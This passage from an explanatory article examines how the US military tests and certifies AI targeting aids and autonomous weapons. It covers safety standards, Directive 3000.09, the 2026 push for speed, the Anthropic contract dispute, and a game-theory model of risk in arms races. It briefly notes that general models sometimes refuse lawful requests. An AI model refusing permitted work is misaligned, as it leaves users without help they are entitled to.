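Nobody has a sound figure for this column. Suppose the software will examine 10,000 civilian vehicles during its service life, and every mistake the analyst misses kills someone. To keep the lifetime risk below one in a million, the software and analyst together must make fewer than one mistake per 10 billion vehicles. By the rule of three, showing this would take about 30 billion independent trials without an error. A programme could use the verbal descriptions instead, but optimistic wording would also give the decision to the programme manager, who is responsible for delivering the system on time.

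The standard acknowledges part of this difficulty. It warns that the probability of failure of a software function "cannot be based on historical data", and tells programmes to consider how much control the software has instead. There are five categories of control, and each determines how much checking the software needs. For software whose failure could kill, the requirements are:

| Control category | What the software does | Required checks |
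|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment with no chance for anyone or anything else to intervene safely | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety testing |
| Semi-autonomous | Leaves time for independent safeguards to act, or shows information that an operator must act on at once | The same |
| Redundant fault-tolerant | Needs someone or something else to complete a command, or informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards | The same, without code analysis |
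| Influential | Informs an operator, who need not act to avoid a mishap | Analysis of requirements and architecture, plus in-depth safety testing |
| No safety impact | Has no control over hazards and provides no safety information | None |

The third category requires several independent safeguards. The targeting aid seems to belong there because an analyst approves each strike, but if the analyst sees only the image and label that the program supplies, that check is hardly independent, and the second category's stricter requirements would be more suitable.

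If a programme skips required checks on software that could kill and is in one of the two strictest categories, it must record the risk as high. This default is sensible because missing evidence counts against the system. But completing the checks removes the automatic high rating, even if the programme still does not know how often a neural network will mistake a bus for a launcher.

Mutuel (2024) warned in the briefing *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* that current requirements were probably not adapted to AI. Her office, which certifies the safety of Army aircraft and missiles, had begun revising its software rules and expected to receive AI systems that make their own decisions but that a person can override.

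She recommended a method called system-theoretic process analysis, which also covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. Engineers ask four questions about every command or action in a system: whether harm could follow from omitting it, from giving it, from giving it at the wrong time, or from continuing it for too long or stopping too soon. For the targeting aid, the second question covers labelling a bus as a launcher, and the third covers a correct label that arrives after the launcher has driven away and a bus has taken its place. The method helps engineers find such cases and write tests for them, but not estimate how often they will occur. Mutuel called it an avenue and not a complete solution.

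The 2012 standard defined a mishap in terms of unintentional death or damage, so it was unclear whether a deliberate strike on a misidentified target counted. An amendment in September 2023 added civilian harm from military operations. According to Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, the Pentagon wanted safety reviews of future weapons to include features such as a planned way to abort after launch, a fail-safe in the sense used for SAC's bombers. A full revision, MIL-STD-882F, was in preparation, and Mutuel's briefing listed machine learning among its subjects. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), lists the amended 2012 standard as the current edition.

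### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Weapons that can select and attack targets without further human input face additional rules under the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09. Its central requirement is that designers let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander might exercise this judgment by deciding where, when and against what kind of target to release an autonomous weapon. The directive does not require a person to approve every attack.

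Developers must also put weapons through rigorous verification and validation and realistic testing. The Department of Defense's summary of the 2023 directive says that a weapon must have demonstrated appropriate performance, reliability and effectiveness under realistic conditions. The previous version required these measures to "ensure" that weapons would work as intended, while the current one requires them to "provide sufficient confidence", which Scharre calls a softer requirement. The new wording is also more accurate, since no amount of testing can ensure that a learned component will never fail. But the directive sets no numerical threshold, so officials must decide for each weapon how much confidence is sufficient.

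With some exceptions, autonomous weapons need approval from several senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the Pentagon can waive one or both reviews "in cases of urgent military need".

The directive covers much less of military AI than is often assumed because it excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons. Its testing rules may therefore not apply to software that recommends targets to a person. A drone that chose a single target for itself would face stricter review than the Maven Smart System, which supported strikes on 13,000 targets in the war with Iran.

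Stephanie Weaver (2026), in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, reported on 8 June that Donald Trump had told the armed forces and security agencies to adopt AI faster. His memorandum allowed 90 days for updating Directive 3000.09. That period ended in September 2026, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has completed the revision. The 2023 text remains the policy until a new version takes effect.

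### The January 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, issued an AI strategy for his department, now called the Department of War (2026). He described military AI as a race and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here broadly means how closely an AI system does what its users intend.

The strategy contains several instructions that affect testing:

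- It lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to rapid fielding, along with contracting, hiring and data sharing.
- A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive requirements that do not come from a statute.
- The armed forces should be able to use the latest AI models within 30 days of public release, and the ability to deliver this is a main criterion for choosing suppliers.
- Officials must measure how fast systems reach users, how much people use them and how they affect missions. Future funding depends mainly on the usage and mission figures.

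The 30-day target leaves little time for thorough testing. To show an error rate below 1 in 10,000, evaluators using all 30 days would need to run about 1,000 independent trials a day without an error. They could finish sooner by testing before public release or by accepting weaker evidence for low-risk uses, such as drafting routine letters. The strategy does not set different standards of evidence for different levels of risk. It also does not require anyone to report error rates, although officials could choose to define "mission impact" to include them.

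The memorandum's public text mentions neither the requirement for human judgment nor Directive 3000.09, so it does not remove the requirement. But it makes the requirement easier to weaken. Because the directive is department policy rather than statute, the board's power to waive non-statutory requirements could, on its face, extend to it. Hegseth also ordered officials to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the strategy. The memorandum has a classified annex, which may contain further instructions.

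The board cannot waive laws passed by Congress, including the section 1638 rule on human control of nuclear weapons and the requirement that major weapon programmes complete operational testing before full-rate production. The testing requirement does little to restrain a software tool that is not a major programme, or an existing system that receives a new model every month.

Targeting doctrine moved in a similar direction in April 2026, when a revision stated that future warfare might require completely autonomous systems. Doctrine guides how commanders plan and fight but does not certify weapons, so an autonomous weapon built to meet this need would still have to pass the directive's reviews or obtain a waiver.

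### Who does the testing

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 so that someone independent of the buyers would oversee realistic tests of major weapons. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff from 94 to 46 and ended its contractor support. He said that the office duplicated work done elsewhere and that the change would save more than $300 million a year. The armed services still run their own operational tests, but the cut left fewer people to challenge their plans and results at a time when machine-learning components were making both harder to judge.

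KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO survey of officials on ten military AI projects, out of more than 300 under development. Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using their projects operationally. Four said their project's requirements did not follow the Pentagon's responsible-AI principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the project after deployment. The division that manages training on the principles had permission to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three of the posts by February 2026. Ten projects cannot represent all 300, and some of those surveyed were at an early stage. But without monitoring, the Pentagon would struggle to tell whether a system performed worse after moving to new terrain.

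On 30 September 2026, Hegseth also announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the use of drones and robots. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it should reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. The team preparing the command will prototype a way of buying equipment that connects operators directly with developers and emphasises rapid testing and fielding, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026).

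This could correct the late user testing that Ding blamed for faults in Patriot and Aegis. Early feedback from operators is a good way to find confusing displays and poor procedures. It is much less likely to reveal an error that occurs once in 10,000 images, so the command would still need large, independent tests.

Although some recent policies favour speed over checking, the Pentagon requires checks on AI-written code. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that, under rules in force since 8 September 2026, developers must treat such code as unverified and a person must approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function. These rules deal with mistakes in written code, which a reviewer can find by reading it. A learned component's behaviour comes from its training, so the same review would not reveal a badly learned rule.

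### The dispute with Anthropic

The January strategy also called for AI models without supplier restrictions on lawful military uses, and ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into contracts for AI services. These terms conflicted with Anthropic's conditions for Claude, which prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. When talks failed in February 2026, Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Anthropic challenged the decision in court.

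Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough to control weapons without human involvement. The Pentagon replied that the law and the military chain of command should determine how the armed forces use a lawful product, and that a supplier should not have a veto during an operation.

The evidence on recognition errors and invented answers supports Anthropic's technical claim. The Pentagon also has a reasonable point about authority, since voters cannot remove a company's executives. A contract is a weak place for a safety rule because it binds only one supplier, and the Pentagon can buy a different model. But "any lawful use" does not settle whether a use is safe, because an officer can lawfully rely on a model that is often wrong.

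### Congress, Britain and China

Congress could put a minimum standard into law. A U.S. Senate (2026) bill from June would make it Pentagon policy to use autonomy and AI as much as practicable, while maintaining "continuous and rigorous human oversight". It is unclear whether this text will become part of the 2027 defence bill. The wording also needs work because, taken literally, "continuous" oversight would rule out a drone that finishes an attack after losing its radio link, even if a pilot had selected the target a few seconds earlier.

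Another proposal would create a system for reporting AI incidents within the Pentagon. According to *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*, it would cover cases where an AI system causes unintended harm, could foreseeably do so, operates outside its approved limits or performs much worse than it should. The reports might eventually supply some of the missing probabilities. To calculate useful rates, officials would also need to count how often people used each system, because 20 errors in 100 uses would call for a very different response than 20 in a million.

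Britain's main policy is JSP 936, which the Ministry of Defence published in 2024. It applies to AI across defence, including decision aids that are not weapons, which Directive 3000.09 does not cover. Parts of the ministry must appoint senior officers responsible for the safe and ethical use of AI, and the most serious risks go to higher authorities. As the GAO survey found in the United States, a broad policy does not show how well individual projects comply.

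China says that AI weapons should remain under human control. In a 2022 paper for UN talks, it proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described as, among other things, operating without human intervention at any stage and being impossible to stop once activated. Few weapons would fit that description. China has published much less than the United States about how it tests military AI, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether its practice is stricter or looser.

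### Four views of the trade

People who favour faster fielding point out that delays can cause deaths. The corrected Patriot software reached Dhahran the day after a Scud killed 28 soldiers there. A guidance module that helps more Ukrainian drones reach their targets cannot save lives until it is approved. A country that adopts AI too slowly might also lose a war or fail to deter one.

Another month of testing is worthwhile if, on average, it prevents more harm than the delay causes. Suppose a system would save two lives a month, and another month of testing has a 30 per cent chance of revealing a fault that would otherwise kill ten people. Testing would save three lives on average, and the delay would lose two. If the chance were only 10 per cent, testing would save one life on average, fewer than the delay would lose. If the system would save nobody that month, as might happen in peacetime,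 testing would be worthwhile in both cases. Weighing risks "as if we were at war", as Hegseth instructed, therefore overstates the harm of delay when the country is at peace.

Dhahran also provides an argument for more testing, since a longer test might have exposed the clock error before the war.

Khlaaf and West, of the AI Now Institute, argue that national security does not require lower safety thresholds. They say that AI companies and some AI safety groups have used fears of an arms race to replace established safety methods with vaguer ones, and that unreliable systems create weaknesses in a country's own defences. They also want democratic institutions to decide how much risk to human life is acceptable. Their argument is strongest where an enemy can exploit a mistake, as with an adversarial image or a stolen model, and weaker where a failure does little harm or where people already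 perform badly. Analysts are themselves wrong about 16 per cent of the time, so requiring an error rate of one in a million from a program that suggests places to search would keep out useful tools.

Others say that safety and performance do not conflict, because a model designed for its military task is both more useful and safer. EdgeRunner AI's case for specialised models is close to this view. A general model that refuses a lawful request or misunderstands a military term is less useful and less safe, and a model with a narrow job is easier to test. This is a good argument at the design stage, when a buyer can pay for a better system, but it does not remove the conflict. Image classifiers trained to resist manipulation are usually less accurate on ordinary pictures, and in 1983 a safer explosive would have given the Navy's missile less range, less power or fewer warheads.

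The argument for setting a minimum testing standard in law is that a service that wants a weapon quickly has reason to waive its own rules, and an administration can rewrite a directive without a vote. Because Congress acts slowly, a technical threshold it set might soon become obsolete, but it could regulate the testing process instead. For example, a statute could require an independent test after every major model update, a recorded error rate and a named official who accepts the risk. Commanders could still field a system with weaknesses, but they would have to identify those weaknesses first.

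### A model of the race

Whether Hegseth is right that moving slowly is the greater danger depends partly on what rivals do. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), analyses this with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on other people's choices.

Two states compete to use a new technology first. Each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and at the end of each round a state below level 3 has a fixed chance of moving up. In every round, each state either waits or deploys a version that its knowledge allows. More capable versions improve a state's chance of winning but carry a greater risk of a disaster that hurts both sides. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and cannot cause a disaster.

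The payoffs are:

| Outcome | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Winning the race | 0 |
| Losing the race | −e |
| A disaster caused by either state | −1 for both |

The number e, between 0 and 1, measures enmity, or how much a state minds its rival winning. In this model, even bitter enemies would rather lose than suffer the disaster. If the race never ends, both states receive a payoff between 0 and −e.

In one set of examples, the leader is at level 2 and the laggard at level 1. If deploying the most capable version available carries a 20 per cent risk of disaster, a single attempt has the following chances:

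| Attempt | Win | Disaster | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, most capable version | 75% | 20% | 5% |
| Leader, less capable version | 45% | 5% | 50% |
| Laggard, only version available | 30% | 20% | 50% |

A simplified calculation shows when a state will take the risk. Let w be its chance of winning with an attempt, d the chance of causing a disaster, and L its chance of losing the race if the attempt settles nothing or if it waits. The attempt has the better expected payoff when

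d / (d + w) < e × L

For the laggard, the left side is 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.30), or 0.4. If L is 80 per cent and e is 0.3, the right side is 0.24, so the laggard waits. If e is 0.6, the right side is 0.48 and the laggard takes the risk. Greater enmity and a greater fear of losing both make a state more willing to cut corners.

A wider American lead would not always make a race safer. A laggard with little chance of winning, or little hostility towards the leader, tends to wait, and the danger grows if it catches up. A hostile laggard with fairly effective technology may take a large risk because that is its best hope of winning. In that case the danger falls if it catches up, since it no longer needs to risk as much.

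### When safer technology brings more danger

If the most capable version of a system becomes less dangerous, each use is less likely to cause a disaster, but states that had been holding back may start to use it. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation.

In their example with e at 0.3, both states hold back at first if the most capable version carries a disaster risk above about 20 per cent, and they use only the less capable version if the laggard catches up. If the risk is below about 17 per cent, both use the most capable version they have from the start. Working through the model's rules with the paper's values gives these results:

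| Disaster risk per attempt with the most capable version | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | Wait, then use the less capable version if tied | about 4% |
| 16% | Use the most capable version at once | about 17% |
| just over 5% | Use the most capable version at once | about 5% |

Reducing the risk from 21 to 16 per cent makes each attempt safer but the race as a whole about four times as dangerous. The total risk rises when a safety improvement is large enough to change the states' behaviour but too small to make the technology safe. Much larger improvements bring the total risk down again. When enmity is high, states may already be using the riskiest version, so an improvement is more likely to reduce the total risk.

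These results depend on several assumptions, including that the disaster hurts both rivals, as an accidental nuclear war would. A mistaken strike on a school mainly harms people who are not making the decision, so fear of a shared disaster does little to prevent it. Another assumption is that the race ends with one decisive victory, whereas Russia and Ukraine have copied and countered each other's drones for years.

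In the model, each state knows its rival's level exactly, but real governments keep such information secret. A government that overestimates its rival may rush when it could safely have waited. Knowledge in the model also grows at a fixed rate, so a state cannot make itself safer by hiring more testers. If it could, cutting a test office would slow the learning that makes waiting worthwhile. No amount of experience gives a real learned component the perfect safety of level 3, because conditions can change and an enemy can look for new weaknesses.

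Finally, the paper assumes that states know the probability of disaster before they choose whether to deploy. A programme trying to place a learned targeting aid in the Pentagon's risk grid lacks that figure. In the paper's example, a government that believes the risk is 16 per cent would deploy at once, although it would have waited if it had known the true risk was 21 per cent.
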